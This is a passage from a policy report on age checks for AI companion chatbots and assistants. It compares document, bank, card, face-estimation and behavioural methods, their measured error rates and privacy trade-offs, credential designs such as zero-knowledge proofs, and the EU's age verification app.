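Adults can also choose between having their age predicted and verifying it. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that adults who verify their age are no longer subject to age prediction. That is a fair offer if the proof reveals only their age, but if it requires a passport, they lose privacy either way.

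The number of adults wrongly flagged also grows over time. If the system wrongly flagged a different 3% of adults each year, about 79,000 of the 900,000 would have had to prove their age after three years. That is still far fewer than under the feature gate, but some of them would be long-standing users.

The table leaves out the 100,000 children. A check on the whole service applies to all of them, but the feature gate never tests a child who only wants friendly conversation. That is a weakness or a strength depending on how dangerous one thinks such conversation is. If the flagging system missed a fifth of the children, 20,000 would keep the adult version without an age check.

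### When to ask

Asking for proof of age at sign-up is easiest on users because they have no relationship with a companion to lose yet. But the operator then collects proof unnecessarily from people who will lose interest within a day.

To keep the advantage of asking for age early, operators have to ask before the conversation starts. Replika's website may ask visitors about their relationships and "what is on your mind lately" before they create an account, and it links the answers to any account they later create. Visitors who reach an age check after those questions have already started to confide.

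A sign-up check also has to stop a child from trying again with a different birth date. Luka told the Garante that it had introduced a 24-hour cooling-off period, which used the account's login details and a browser cookie to block repeat attempts by children the app had turned away. A child could presumably get around it with a different email address and browser. It is still worth having because it makes lying slightly less convenient for children without inconveniencing adults.

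Checking a user's age when they first open a restricted feature makes the reason for the check clear. Fanvue, a platform where creators publish adult content, doesn't check age at sign-up, only when someone tries to view or search for such content. Australia's codes let companion chatbots check age either at log-on or when a user tries to access or generate restricted material.

The drawback of requiring proof of age only before explicit roleplay is that anyone who provides it reveals that they wanted explicit roleplay. A check on everyone does not reveal what a particular user came for. Operators who gate a single feature therefore have more reason to use a method that hides the user's name.

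It is also better to put the age check in the settings, where people go deliberately, and have the chatbot steer away from explicit material until the user has passed the check. A check that popped up whenever the chatbot introduced sexual content unasked would advertise that content, and the user would have to decide in the middle of an intimate scene whether to verify their age.

Asking for proof of age after months of use is hardest on adults who are attached to their companions, but sometimes an operator can't avoid it. When JanitorAI introduced age checks in April 2026, existing users in Australia and Brazil also had to pass them, although their characters and chats did not change. A late check can also be the only way to respond to new evidence that a user is a child.

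That evidence can come from outside the chats. According to Replika's *How do I change my birthday information*, users have 24 to 48 hours to correct a mistaken birth date. After that, they must confirm their age before they can chat with their companion again. Users can see why they are being asked, because the request follows from something they did openly.

Operators then have to decide how often to repeat the check. Some services in Australia accept one check for all later sessions, while others may ask at every session. Repeating the check catches a child using an adult's unlocked phone, but a service with 270,000 verified adults that asked again every month would make more than three million requests a year. An operator worried about shared phones could offer a PIN for the restricted feature, which protects against a curious child without collecting more evidence of age.

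### What named services ask for now

Before 2026, most companion services accepted the age users gave. eSafety found that between July and September 2025 Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi all relied on app store ratings, self-declaration or both. Apple's age checks applied only if parents had turned on parental controls. Chai took no action against users it found to be below its minimum age.

Regulation quickly changed what companion platforms restrict and when they check age in Australia. Biometric Update's *Australia expands age checks to AI chatbots, app stores, porn sites* reports that Replika, ChatGPT and Claude were among the services that began rolling out age assurance about a week before the country's new codes took effect in March 2026. Character.AI introduced checks there early in the year and stopped offering chat to under-18s. Chai now requires Australians to have a paid subscription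 to talk to its companions. Chub AI withdrew from the country.

The table gives current practice at several services. The entries for Replika, JanitorAI, Claude and ChatGPT come from the companies' own pages, Nomi's from eSafety, and Meta's from ITIF.

| Service | What it asks for | When | What this unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | Birth date from everyone; selfie or identity document from some | Sign-up; later if the law requires proof or the company doubts the stated age | The whole service, or the feature that requires proof |
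| Nomi | Name, age and gender | Account creation | The whole service, including sexual conversation |
| Meta's AI characters | A parent's approval, for teenagers | Before a teenager uses the characters | The characters |
| JanitorAI | Face estimate, identity document or a reusable proof from an earlier check | Once, on connecting from Australia, Brazil or the UK | The whole service |
| Claude | Confirmation of being 18 or over; proof from some | Sign-up; later if signals suggest a minor | The whole service |
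| ChatGPT | Proof of age, for adults whom the company has taken for minors | After age prediction puts the account in the teenage version | The adult version |

Nomi's entry may soon be out of date, because the company has told eSafety that it will add further age assurance. Meta's rule depends on the company knowing who is a teenager. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) describes Meta's general age check, in which an outside firm estimates age from a selfie. Anyone who looks too young or declines the scan has to send a photo of an identity document.

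Replika combines several of the scopes. Everyone gives a birth date, but only people in certain places, or whose age the company doubts, have to prove it. An adult who declines a required check loses access to the service, or only to the feature that requires the check. The policy does not say which features this applies to or what would make the company doubt someone's age, so a new user can't tell how likely they are to face a check.

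At most of these services, how likely users are to be checked depends more on where they are than on how risky their activity on the service is. JanitorAI describes its checks as "not a product choice" and has no plans to extend them beyond the three countries whose laws require them. A 15-year-old in Manchester now has to get past a face scan or an ID check to reach its characters, while one in Toronto does not.

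## Choosing a method and measuring its errors

An operator can check a user's age using a document, information from a bank or card company, the user's face or their behaviour. Each method sometimes passes a minor as an adult (a false acceptance) and sometimes treats an adult as a minor (a false rejection). To compare methods, an operator needs to know how often each error happens near the age of 18, whom it affects, and what data the check collects from users.

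Researchers have studied errors in age assurance less than they have studied privacy. Of the 85 publications that Ma and colleagues reviewed, 52 raised concerns about rights and access and 46 about privacy, but only 25 about accuracy, error and fairness. The best independent measurements are of software that estimates age from faces, because the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs an open test of it.

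### Documents and selfies

In a document check, the user photographs a passport or driving licence, and software reads the birth date and looks for signs of forgery. The user then takes a selfie or a short video. A liveness test looks for signs that the camera is filming a living person rather than a printed photo or a replayed video, and face-matching software compares the new image with the one on the document. The checker then tells the service whether the user is over 18. The checker now holds a name, a birth date, a document number and two images of the same face.

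Software that correctly reads the birth date on an identity document can tell a user who turned 18 yesterday from one who turns 18 tomorrow, which no age estimate can do. Some adults still fail the check because they have no accepted document (an estimated 11% of Americans have no photo ID), because their camera takes a blurred picture, or because their face has changed since the document's photo. Some minors pass by using a convincing forgery or an account that an adult has already verified.

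The selfie helps stop a child from using someone else's document, but not from using someone else's account. According to Lueks and colleagues, German law addresses both by requiring providers of hardcore pornography to identify users reliably and authenticate them securely on each access. That makes a shared account much less useful to a child, but adults also have to authenticate every time they visit.

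NIST tests face matching and fake-image detection in separate programmes. Neither programme measures the error rate of a whole document check, which also depends on how many people lack a document or give up halfway. An operator can measure that rate only on its own users.

### Banks, cards and phone companies

In a bank check, the user chooses their bank, logs in on the bank's own page and agrees to let it confirm that they are over 18. In a card check, the user enters credit card details and the checker asks the issuer whether the card is valid. A valid card counts as proof of age because issuers generally reserve credit cards for adults. A phone company can confirm whether its records list a number as an adult's. *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) includes all three among the methods that Ofcom, the British regulator, accepts as potentially highly effective.

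These checks reveal less about the user than a passport does, since the service may receive only a yes or no. A bank has its customer's birth date on file, so its answer is as exact as one based on an identity document. But the checks wrongly refuse adults who have no bank account or credit card, or whose phone contract is in a parent's or partner's name. These errors probably affect young adults more often than older ones.

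A credit card shows that an adult holds the account, but not who is typing the number. A child can use a parent's card, and in some countries a parent can add a child to their account. Debit cards are even weaker evidence of age, because banks issue them to children. Chai's rule that Australians must have a paid subscription to talk to its companions is therefore a weaker check than it looks, unless the company accepts only credit cards. Operators will struggle to measure how often children use a parent's card to pass, because a child's payment looks the same in the data as the parent's. The parent may notice the charge on a statement, though, a safeguard that a face scan lacks.

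### Estimating age from a face

Rijo describes four steps in estimating age from a face. Software finds the face in the picture, a liveness test rules out photographs of photographs, and a model trained on faces of known age produces a number. The operator's rule then turns the number into a decision. The method doesn't require anyone to keep the image, but the user has to trust the checker to delete it.

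NIST's test is the best evidence on how well facial age estimation works. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) run each developer's software on about eleven million official photographs of people whose ages are on record, and they update the results as developers submit new versions. The rates below, from the August 2025 edition, show how often the software judged people in portraits from US immigration offices to be 25 or older, averaged over both sexes and six regions of birth. The developers listed range from the best in the test to the worst.

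| Developer | Aged 14 | Aged 16 | Aged 17 | Aged 18 | Aged 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia | 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.9% | 3.0% | 10.2% |
| Regula | 0.1% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 4.0% | 12.0% |
| Yoti | 1.0% | 3.9% | 6.7% | 8.7% | 24.2% |
| Daon | 3.1% | 9.6% | 14.3% | 16.8% | 29.9% |
| Hangzhuo Ailu | 24.6% | 44.4% | 52.2% | 59.0% | 71.7% |

Error rates vary widely between suppliers. If a service passed everyone who looked 25 or older, Idemia's software would admit about one 17-year-old in fifty, and Hangzhuo Ailu's would admit half. So when a company's privacy policy mentions "facial age estimation", readers learn very little about how many children get in.

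The software has improved since. In the report of 15 May 2026, the developer Dermalog had the lowest false acceptance rate at a pass mark of 25, at 1.7%, plus or minus one percentage point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. The article doesn't specify which ages that figure covers, so it may not be comparable with the table. Still, Dermalog's two entries in the 2025 edition passed 13% and 15% of 17-year-olds, which suggests a large improvement. NIST updated its results again on 29 July 2026.

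Errors are likely to be larger in use than in the test. Immigration offices take portraits with good lighting and a standard pose, while companion users take selfies wherever they are. On webcam pictures from border crossings, the average error for people aged 18 to 24 rose from 3.3 to 4.3 years for Yoti and from 2.2 to 2.6 years for Regula. The test also leaves out disguises, make-up and deliberate attempts to fool the software.

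Age estimates also vary between images of the same person. Hanaoka and colleagues ran the software on thousands of daily self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, taken in nearly the same pose each time, and even the most consistent developers' estimates varied by about two years. In a one-minute video, the estimates changed when the subject talked, smiled or put on thick-rimmed glasses. Repeated attempts therefore give a minor a better chance of passing. A 17-year-old with a 2.4% chance of passing each attempt would have a 22% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts if the attempts were independent. They aren't, because someone who looks young in one attempt is likely to look young in the next, so the true figure lies between 2.4% and 22%. An operator should limit the number of attempts and offer another method to adults who run out of them.

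Age estimation is much less useful for telling younger teenagers apart. Rijo reports Ofcom's view that current techniques separate adults from under-18s reasonably well, but that far fewer can separate a 14-year-old from a 16-year-old. California's SB 1119 lets users keep saved conversations only if they are 16 or older, so an operator there should not rely on a face scan to enforce that age limit.

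### The buffer age and its price

Age estimates are commonly off by two years, so a service that passed everyone estimated to be 18 or older would admit many 16- and 17-year-olds. Services therefore set a pass mark above the legal limit, called a buffer age or, by NIST, a challenge age. Anyone who appears younger than the pass mark goes on to a second check, usually of a document or a card. For a limit of 18, the pass mark is usually 25. Shops in Britain have long asked customers who look under 25 for proof of age for the same reason.

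The buffer causes some adults to fail the age check. The next table shows the effect of raising the pass mark from 25 to 28. The figures for adults assume equal numbers at every age from 18 to 71.

| Developer | 17-year-olds passed at 25 | 17-year-olds passed at 28 | Adults sent to a second check at 25 | Adults sent to a second check at 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia | 1.9% | 0.7% | 14.0% | 19.4% |
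| Regula | 2.4% | 0.5% | 12.6% | 19.0% |
| Yoti | 6.7% | 1.9% | 9.2% | 15.2% |
| Hangzhuo Ailu | 52.2% | 26.3% | 4.8% | 10.7% |

Suppose a service has 1,000 minors, spread evenly from 14 to 17, and 9,000 adults, spread evenly from 18 to 71. With Regula's software, raising the pass mark from 25 to 28 would stop about eight more minors and send about 576 more adults to a second check, or roughly 75 adults for each extra minor. That may be justified for gambling or weapons, but it is hard to defend for a companion service, where the second check usually asks for the document users most want to keep separate from their chats.

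Hanaoka and colleagues also publish a summary rate that weights each age by its share of the population and by how likely people of that age are to try the check. By that measure, Regula's software passes 0.3% of minors at a pass mark of 25, compared with an unweighted average of 1% for ages 14 to 17. Both figures are legitimate, but an operator that sees 0.3% in a sales brochure should ask for the rate at 17.

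The average for adults hides the difference between younger and older adults, which matters more for companion platforms. At a pass mark of 25, the software should send nearly everyone under 25 to a second check. Regula's software passes only 4% of 18-year-olds, so the other 96% have to prove their age some other way. In a population spread evenly across ages 18 to 71, people aged 18 to 24 make up 13%, about the same as the share of adults the software stops.

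A service with younger users would therefore stop a far larger share of its adults. If the software stopped three-quarters of adults under 25 and 3% of older ones, it would stop about 12% of an adult population spread evenly across ages, close to Regula's measured rate. If half the adults on a companion service were under 25, the same software would stop 39% of them. Most of these young adults would gain nothing from the face scan, because they would hand over a picture of their face, fail, and then have to hand over a document as well. A service should tell users about the pass mark beforehand and let anyone under 25 go straight to another method.

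### Errors by sex, origin and skin tone

Facial age estimation makes more mistakes about some groups than others. NIST doesn't record skin tone. Hanaoka and colleagues argue that the software is probably sensitive to many facial features, such as cheekbones and eyebrows, so they use region of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity. The table shows the share of 17-year-olds whom the software judged to be 25 or older.

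| Born in | Regula, girls | Regula, boys | Yoti, girls | Yoti, boys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Africa | 7% | 0.3% | 11% | 1.2% |
| East Asia | 1.3% | 0.2% | 12% | 2.0% |
| Eastern Europe | 2% | 0.0% | 5% | 0.6% |

The samples are small, so the larger figures could be off by two or three percentage points, but both developers' software clearly passes 17-year-old girls far more often than boys of the same age. Services that rely on this software protect girls less well. This matters on companion services because some teenagers have described chatbots making unwanted sexual advances.

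The same tendency to overestimate women's ages makes adult women less likely than adult men to fail an age check. In the May 2026 results, software from Entrust failed to pass 6.0% of women and 12.8% of men, according to Biometric Update.

A software update can reduce errors for one group but not another. An early version of Neurotechnology's software judged 84% of 17-year-old boys born in West Africa to be 25 or older, compared with 6% of those born in Eastern Europe. The next version cut the West African figure to 10%, but the figure for East Asian boys stayed at about 37%. A single average would have shown a large improvement and hidden the lack of progress for East Asian boys.

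Australia's government paid A$6.5 million for a trial of age assurance products in 2025. The trial's published conclusions about skin tone are hard to reconcile. Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial's statement on bias called into question in data analysis* quotes the final report as finding "no significant evidence" of systemic disparity across skin tone groups. But the trial also found more false acceptances among users with darker skin and those aged 16 to 20, according to Biometric Update's *Age assurance tech trial highlights providers for verification, estimation*. The Guardian analysed the data and found that the software was less accurate for people with an Indigenous or south-east Asian background.

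The Age Assurance Technology Trial's own summary, *Part D*, reports that some systems were less accurate for non-Caucasian users, older adults and women near the age limit, and that developers had too few Indigenous faces in their data. It is reasonable to trust these observations over the trial's reassuring headline conclusion, because a test with few Indigenous participants could easily miss a real gap. According to a re-analysis by the Free Speech Union of Australia, a campaign group, the trial recommended a system that would treat more than 40% of 10-year-olds as over 16, and produced no evidence about disabled people. The group has an interest in finding fault, but a trial meant to inform national policy should have included disabled people.

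The trial also found more false rejections in poor light, at odd angles and with cheap cameras. People who use an AI companion in bed at night on an old phone are likely to face all three problems.

### Inference from behaviour, and ChatGPT for Teens

In age inference, a model predicts from an account's signals whether its owner is a minor, and the service restricts accounts predicted to belong to minors. Adults don't have to provide any extra information.

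OpenAI runs the most prominent example of age prediction. Its model considers how long an account has existed, when its owner is active, how usage changes over time and the user's stated age, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*. The company's help page also lists the general topics users talk about, so the model uses the content of conversations as well as their timing.

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a separate version of its assistant. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains that the company automatically moves users into this version if they state an age from 13 to 17 or if the model estimates that they are under 18. The teen version should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. It also reminds users to take breaks, treats subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders more cautiously, and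 guides pupils who seem to want their homework done for them to work through it themselves. Parents who link their accounts can set quiet hours.

When the model misclassifies an adult as a teenager, OpenAI emails them and prompts them in ChatGPT to verify their age. It removes the restrictions if they prove that they are 18 or over. Because predictions can change, someone can lose the adult version after using it for months. If they use ChatGPT as a partner, their companion suddenly stops expressing affection.

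No one outside the company knows how often this happens. The launch announcement gives no misclassification rate, although it describes published tests of how the model answers teenagers on sensitive subjects. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its automated systems can make mistakes. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's* reports that, according to the company, deploying age prediction helps it learn which signals improve accuracy. Such systems do develop this way, but it means that errors affect users while the company is still finding out how many there are.

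Operators can't easily tell from their own records how many adults an age-inference model wrongly restricts or how many minors it misses. Suppose the model restricts 1,000 accounts, and 300 of the owners prove that they are adults while 700 do nothing. Those 700 include minors as well as adults who don't mind the restrictions or won't show a document, so the share of adults among the restricted accounts could be anywhere from 30% to nearly 100%. The records also don't identify the minors whom the model misses. To estimate both errors, an operator would have to run the model on accounts whose owners' ages are known from another source, such as those of adult volunteers and of children taking part with their parents' consent. A regulator could reasonably ask for those results before accepting inference as a safeguard.

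Inference also has no account history to draw on when people use a chatbot without an account. Koh (2026) notes in *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors* that registration is voluntary on ChatGPT and that Google's Gemini doesn't require a Google account to start a conversation. Companion services depend on memory, so most of their users will have accounts, but a lonely 13-year-old can use a general assistant without one.

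### How many of the people stopped are adults

An age check with a low error rate can still wrongly refuse many adults, because most services have many more adults than minors. On a service with 21 million accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors, a check that admits 5% of minors and refuses 3% of adults would admit 105,000 minors and refuse 567,000 adults.

- Minors admitted: 5% of 2.1 million, or 105,000.
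- Minors refused: the remaining 1,995,000.
- Adults refused: 3% of 18.9 million, or 567,000.
- Adults as a share of everyone refused: 567,000 out of 2,562,000, or 22%.

If only 2% of the accounts belonged to minors, the same check with the same error rates would refuse 399,000 minors and about 617,000 adults, so 61% of the people refused would be adults.

In general, if *p* is the share of users who are minors, *a* the false acceptance rate and *r* the false rejection rate, then:

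adult share of refusals = (1 − *p*)*r* ÷ [(1 − *p*)*r* + *p*(1 − *a*)]

With these error rates, adults outnumber minors among the people refused whenever minors make up less than about 3% of users. To judge a check, an operator therefore needs both its error rates and an estimate of the share of users who are minors. The ages users enter at sign-up will understate that share.

Measured error rates can replace the assumed ones for face estimation. Regula's software, with a pass mark of 25, admits about 1% of minors aged 14 to 17 and sends 12.6% of adults to a second check.

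| | Assumed rates, 10% minors | Assumed rates, 2% minors | Regula, 10% minors | Regula, 2% minors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minors admitted | 105,000 | 21,000 | 21,000 | 4,200 |
| Adults stopped | 567,000 | 617,000 | 2.38 million | 2.59 million |
| Adults as a share of those stopped | 22% | 61% | 53% | 86% |

With one of the best face estimators in the test, more than half of the people sent to a second check would be adults, even on a service where one user in ten is a minor. If half the adults were under 25, the software would stop about 7.4 million of them.

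How many of the 2.38 million adults would lose access depends on the second check. If it accepted only photo ID and 11% of them had none, about 260,000 (1.4% of the service's adults) would be unable to pass. If only 23% completed an ID check, as in the experiment by Lin and colleagues, about 1.8 million (9.7%) would not get through. The assumed 3% is therefore plausible for a well-run check with several fallbacks, but optimistic if documents are the only fallback.

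A feature gate reduces every number in proportion to demand for the feature. If 30% of adults wanted explicit roleplay, about 710,000 would go on to a second check.

### Which check to offer first

For explicit roleplay on a service whose users are mostly over 25, facial age estimation is a sensible first option, provided the checker deletes the image immediately. Most adults will pass without giving their name. Those who don't pass should be able to choose between a bank check, a credit card and an identity document, with the document as the last resort because it reveals the most. Subscribers who already pay by credit card could use that card as proof of age and skip the face scan.

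Where most users are under 25, platforms should offer the bank or card check first, because a face scan would only add a step. Some users of any age will distrust face scans, so platforms should show everyone the alternatives before asking for one. An age token would be better than any of these methods for people who can get one.

Age inference suits a general assistant, where verifying everyone's age would be excessive and an adult misclassified as a minor loses access only to romance and some explicit material. It is a poor fit for a romantic companion because roleplay can mislead the model and a misclassified adult loses the whole relationship.

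If the arithmetic above is roughly right, requiring documents from everyone on a companion service would protect a few thousand minors but exclude perhaps hundreds of thousands of adults. Output filters and crisis protocols can also protect the minors who get through. Someone worried mainly about children could still argue that a service offering sexual roleplay should ask everyone for a document, and that argument has force where a single false acceptance does grave harm. After the Australian trial, Biometric Update drew a similar conclusion, that verification is the better tool where the risk is high and estimation can work where the stakes are lower.

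Every method collects data from minors, including those it turns away. Lueks and colleagues describe a circular problem in European law, where a checking firm may need a parent's consent to process a young child's data but can't know that the user is a child until it has done the check. Not storing face-based age estimates limits the harm, even if it doesn't resolve the legal problem.

### Whether checks reduce minors' use

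Teenagers blocked by an age check may still use AI companions by borrowing an adult's login, using a VPN, or moving to a service that doesn't check age. Whether a check justifies the burden it puts on adults depends on how many of the minors it blocks stop using companions altogether.

Britain has the longer experience, since the new checks under its Online Safety Act began in July 2025, mainly for pornography. The evidence about children is thin and disputed. According to its topic page *facial age estimation (FAE)*, the trade publication Biometric Update carried a report that questioned claims of children fooling face scans and bypassing checks with VPNs. The claims may well be exaggerated, as early stories about new rules often are, but Biometric Update is not a neutral judge because it covers the industry that sells these checks.

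The Lucy Faithfull Foundation's poll of pornography users suggests that sites without age checks remain easy to find, but it doesn't show how many minors use them. VPN downloads would be ambiguous evidence, because adults who dislike face scans use VPNs too.

Australia's codes for companion chatbots have applied only since March 2026, so there has been little time to measure their effects. Fewer services are now open to children, since Chub AI is gone and Character.AI no longer offers open-ended chat to under-18s. A 13-year-old with a passing interest in those services may have lost it, but a determined one still has alternatives. The nearest is a general assistant, since far more Australian children use one than use a companion chatbot. Switching could be an improvement if the teenager moves to ChatGPT for Teens, which avoids romance, but it could be worse if they find a small foreign service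 with no output filter or crisis protocol.

Researchers could better measure the effect of age checks with a survey. Because JanitorAI checks ages in only three countries, they could compare how often British and Canadian teenagers use it before and after April 2026. They would also have to ask about relational use in any product, or they would count a teenager who moved from JanitorAI to another chatbot as a success.

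Koh argues that without consistent age checks, users will move to the chatbots with the fewest restrictions and defeat the effort to protect minors. The prediction is plausible, but Koh offers no measurements to support it. Even if the prediction is right, a uniform rule would not stop users from moving to companies that don't obey it. Singapore, where Koh writes, has since April required app stores to stop under-18s from downloading inappropriate apps. That requirement covers many companies at once, but it doesn't cover companions that run in a web browser.

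Whether a check is proportionate depends partly on displacement. If a check refuses 950 of every 1,000 minors who try it and 400 of those find another way in or switch to another service, it prevents use by 550, while the burden on adults is the same as if it had stopped all 950. Lawmakers who credit it with all 950 refusals overstate its benefit, and opponents who call it a failure because of the 400 overlook the other 550.

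Methods also differ in how easily a minor can pass them using an adult's details. A card number is nearly as easy to borrow as a password, while a selfie match requires the adult to take part. Whichever method the adult used, a child who knows the password can use the account the adult already verified. Zhang Renwen, a communication researcher in Singapore quoted by Koh, proposes youth safety filters as the default for all users. Adults who have proved their age should be able to turn off the filter on sexual content, but keeping the other safeguards on would give a child using a parent's account some protection.

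## Proving age without revealing identity

A passport, a bank login and a face scan all reveal more than a user's age, but the companion service doesn't have to receive any of them. What it learns depends on where the check happens and what the checker passes on. Lueks and colleagues distinguish three architectures: an online check at the moment of access, a check by the user's own device, and a credential that a trusted body issues once and the user shows later. Most methods of establishing age work with more than one of these. For example, a selfie can be sent to a checking firm or processed on the user's phone.

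### One adult, three architectures

Suppose that Dana, who is 34, wants to talk to a romantic chatbot under a nickname, and the service has to establish that she is over 18. An online check works like this:

1. Dana asks to use the chatbot, and the service sends her to a checking firm or to her bank.
2. The firm asks for a photograph of her passport and a selfie, or the bank asks her to log in.
3. The firm or the bank tells the service that she is over 18, and the service lets her in.

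Lueks and colleagues expect that using an outside firm to check ages will be by far the most common arrangement, because few services have the expertise to run checks themselves. The service never sees the user's passport, but the firm knows the user's name and which service sent them. The researchers doubt that any design can fully remove this leak, since the check and the visit happen at the same time.

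The leak matters even if the firm never sees a chat. In *Privacy-Preserving Age Verification—and Its Limitations* (2025), Steven Bellovin, an emeritus professor of computer science at Columbia University, points out that if only sexual sites require an age check, a record in the checker's database in effect shows that the person wanted to see pornography. Likewise, a record held by a firm that checked ages only for romantic chatbots would in effect show that the person wanted to use one.

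With a device-based check, Dana's phone does the work:

1. When she sets up the phone, it reads the chip in her identity card or estimates her age from a selfie, and stores the result.
2. When she opens the chatbot, the phone tells the service that she is over 18, and the service accepts the answer.

When the phone checks the user's age and sends the service only the answer, the evidence never leaves the phone, which probably had access to most of it already. Lueks and colleagues therefore see no new privacy risk. The service also has very little to build, but it can't verify the answer, and a phone that someone has tampered with could send any answer.

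A credential separates the check from the visit in a different way:

1. Dana shows her evidence once to an issuer, such as a government agency, a bank or a checking firm. The issuer puts a digitally signed credential in a wallet app on her phone.
2. When the chatbot asks for proof, the wallet uses the credential to produce a proof that its holder is over 18.
3. The service checks mathematically that a trusted issuer stands behind the proof. It doesn't have to contact the issuer.

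A tampered phone can't forge such a proof, and the issuer isn't involved in the visit. However, credentials and device-based checks both store a result for later use, so a child needs an adult's help only once. Lueks and colleagues stress that stronger cryptography doesn't solve this. An online check that stored nothing would require an adult's help at every visit, but companion services have accounts and will normally record the result, so the child would again need help only once.

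The table shows who learns what about Dana.

| Design | Her name | Her birth date | The service she visits | Her chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online, the service checks her document | Service | Service | Service | Service |
| Online, an outside firm checks it | Firm | Firm | Firm and service | Service |
| Device-based | Nobody outside the phone | Nobody outside the phone | Service | Service |
| Credential with single-use tokens | Issuer | Issuer | Service, and the issuer if the two compare records | Service |
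| Credential with a zero-knowledge proof | Issuer | Issuer | Service | Service |

The service holds the user's chats in every design, and these or a card payment may still identify her. If she got the app from Apple's or Google's store, that company will also know that she installed it.

### Tokens, unlinkability and zero-knowledge proofs

A computer forgets nothing unless somebody programs it to, so a digital credential needs technical protection to be as private as a card shown in a shop. Lueks and colleagues name three properties:

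- selective disclosure, meaning that the wallet can reveal "over 18" without the name or birth date stored beside it
- issuer unlinkability, meaning that the issuer can't find out where Dana uses her credential
- verifier unlinkability, meaning that services can't recognise her from the proofs she shows them

Some wallets only partly protect a user's identity. *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026) describes a design in which a trusted "notary" app signs individual items of information, so a user might prove her age by showing a signed birth date. A chatbot doesn't need her birth date, and an operator that also has her home town could combine the two to identify her.

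Single-use tokens are simpler. An issuer might load 30 onto Dana's phone, each with its own serial number and the statement "over 18". She uses number 4471 on the romantic chatbot and number 4472 on a dating site. The two services can't tell from the numbers that they share a customer. But the issuer may have recorded that both numbers went to Dana, and if the chatbot's operator hands over its list of numbers, willingly or under a court order, the issuer can link her name to the account. Batches of tokens therefore provide verifier unlinkability, as long as nobody uses a token twice, but not issuer unlinkability.

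A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. According to EFF, the person proving something usually commits to it first. The other side then sends an unpredictable challenge that only someone with the right information can reliably answer.

In a toy example with small numbers, Dana's phone has to prove that it holds a secret number, 7, without sending it. The phone calculates 2 to the power of 7, which is 128, and divides by 23. The remainder, 13, is its public number. Anyone could find the 7 by trying each power of 2, but with numbers hundreds of digits long, the search would be impractical.

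1. The phone picks a fresh random number, 4, and sends the service 2⁴, which is 16.
2. The service replies with a random challenge, 3.
3. The phone multiplies the challenge by its secret and adds its random number: 3 × 7 + 4 = 25. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps in this system, so it sends the remainder after division by 11, which is 3.
4. The service calculates 2³, which is 8. It then calculates 16 × 13³, which also leaves a remainder of 8. The results match, so it accepts the proof.

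A phone without the secret could prepare an answer to one challenge in advance, but it would fail on the others. Repeated rounds or larger numbers make the chance of a lucky guess negligible. The service learns nothing about the secret, because it could have produced the numbers 16, 3 and 3 itself by choosing a challenge and an answer first, then calculating the opening number from them.

In this toy version, the service sees the public number 13 every time and could recognise Dana by it. A real age credential hides the public number too. The issuer signs Dana's secret number together with the statement "over 18", and her phone proves that it holds a number with such a signature, without showing the number or the signature. Neither a service nor the issuer can match one proof to another. The phone can also send the whole proof at once if it generates the challenge itself, by running its opening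 message through a function whose output nobody can control.

According to Lueks and colleagues, credentials of this kind have existed since the early 2000s and cryptographers have examined them thoroughly. In 2025 Google proposed proving age directly from the digital data in a modern passport or identity card, with no separate step to issue a credential. Lueks and colleagues describe that scheme as highly complex and not yet verified by other cryptographers.

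Bellovin's paper shows how the older mathematics could work on today's web. An identity provider checks a person's documents once and issues a primary credential. The holder can then obtain any number of subcredentials, each of which provably comes from a genuine primary credential but can't be linked to it or to the others. Updating billions of browsers would be impractical, so a second organisation would turn a subcredential into an ordinary security certificate that existing software supports. This organisation would have to be independent of the identity provider, and the traffic would have to pass through Tor, a network that hides internet addresses, because an address can link two otherwise unlinkable records.

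Checking whether a credential has been revoked can also let services track its holder. If Dana loses her phone, the issuer has to revoke her credential, so services need to check that a credential is still valid. *ShadowPath* (2026) explains that if this check reveals the credential's position on a list, services can use that position to recognise the same user, even if the proof of age is private. It proposes that the wallet look up the credential's status on a local copy of the list and prove the result without revealing the position.

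### What is being built in 2026

The European Union's age verification app, nicknamed the mini-wallet, is a smaller version of the digital identity wallet that each member state must offer residents by the end of 2026. Under the European Commission's *Blueprint for an age verification solution to help protect minors online*, users download the app and get a proof of age from an official document, from another app that already has their age (such as a banking app), or offline from a third party. In a demonstration that Biometric Update describes, the app scanned a passport, compared it on the phone with a video selfie, and sent no data to an outside server.

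Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said on 15 April 2026 that the technology for the EU's age verification app was ready, according to the European Commission's *European age verification app to keep children safe online* (2026). Within hours, researchers reported flaws that could expose biometric data and let users bypass the check, according to CyberInsider. The next day, the security consultant Paul Moore claimed to have hacked the app's code in under two minutes. The Brussels Times' *European Commission still needs to tinker with age verification app* reported that the Commission then acknowledged the app needed further work.

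Outsiders found early bugs in the published code before most people had the app, which is partly a sign that publishing it works. Two other weaknesses are more worrying. EFF reports that a researcher built a browser extension that made the system accept the same "over 18" token repeatedly, without a fresh check. Moore also described relay attacks, in which software passes the request to a device that can supply genuine proof. Because the proof is genuine, there is no forgery to detect, and Moore expects such attacks to keep working after the Commission has switched on every planned protection.

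In TechRadar's *First your age, next your identity*, a Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission also relies on parents and that the app aims at "avoiding the unintended exposure of kids to inappropriate content". That aim is reasonable for a pornographic page a child might open by accident, but it is less useful for companion platforms, since a teenager who signs up for one and returns every night usually does so by choice.

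The app also offers less privacy than advertised. The European Commission says that users' data is safe and that the app uses zero-knowledge proofs. Biometric Update found that these were ready to activate on Android but unfinished on iPhones, whose users would get batches of single-use tokens instead. EFF reports that the proofs worked only in a closed demonstration version.

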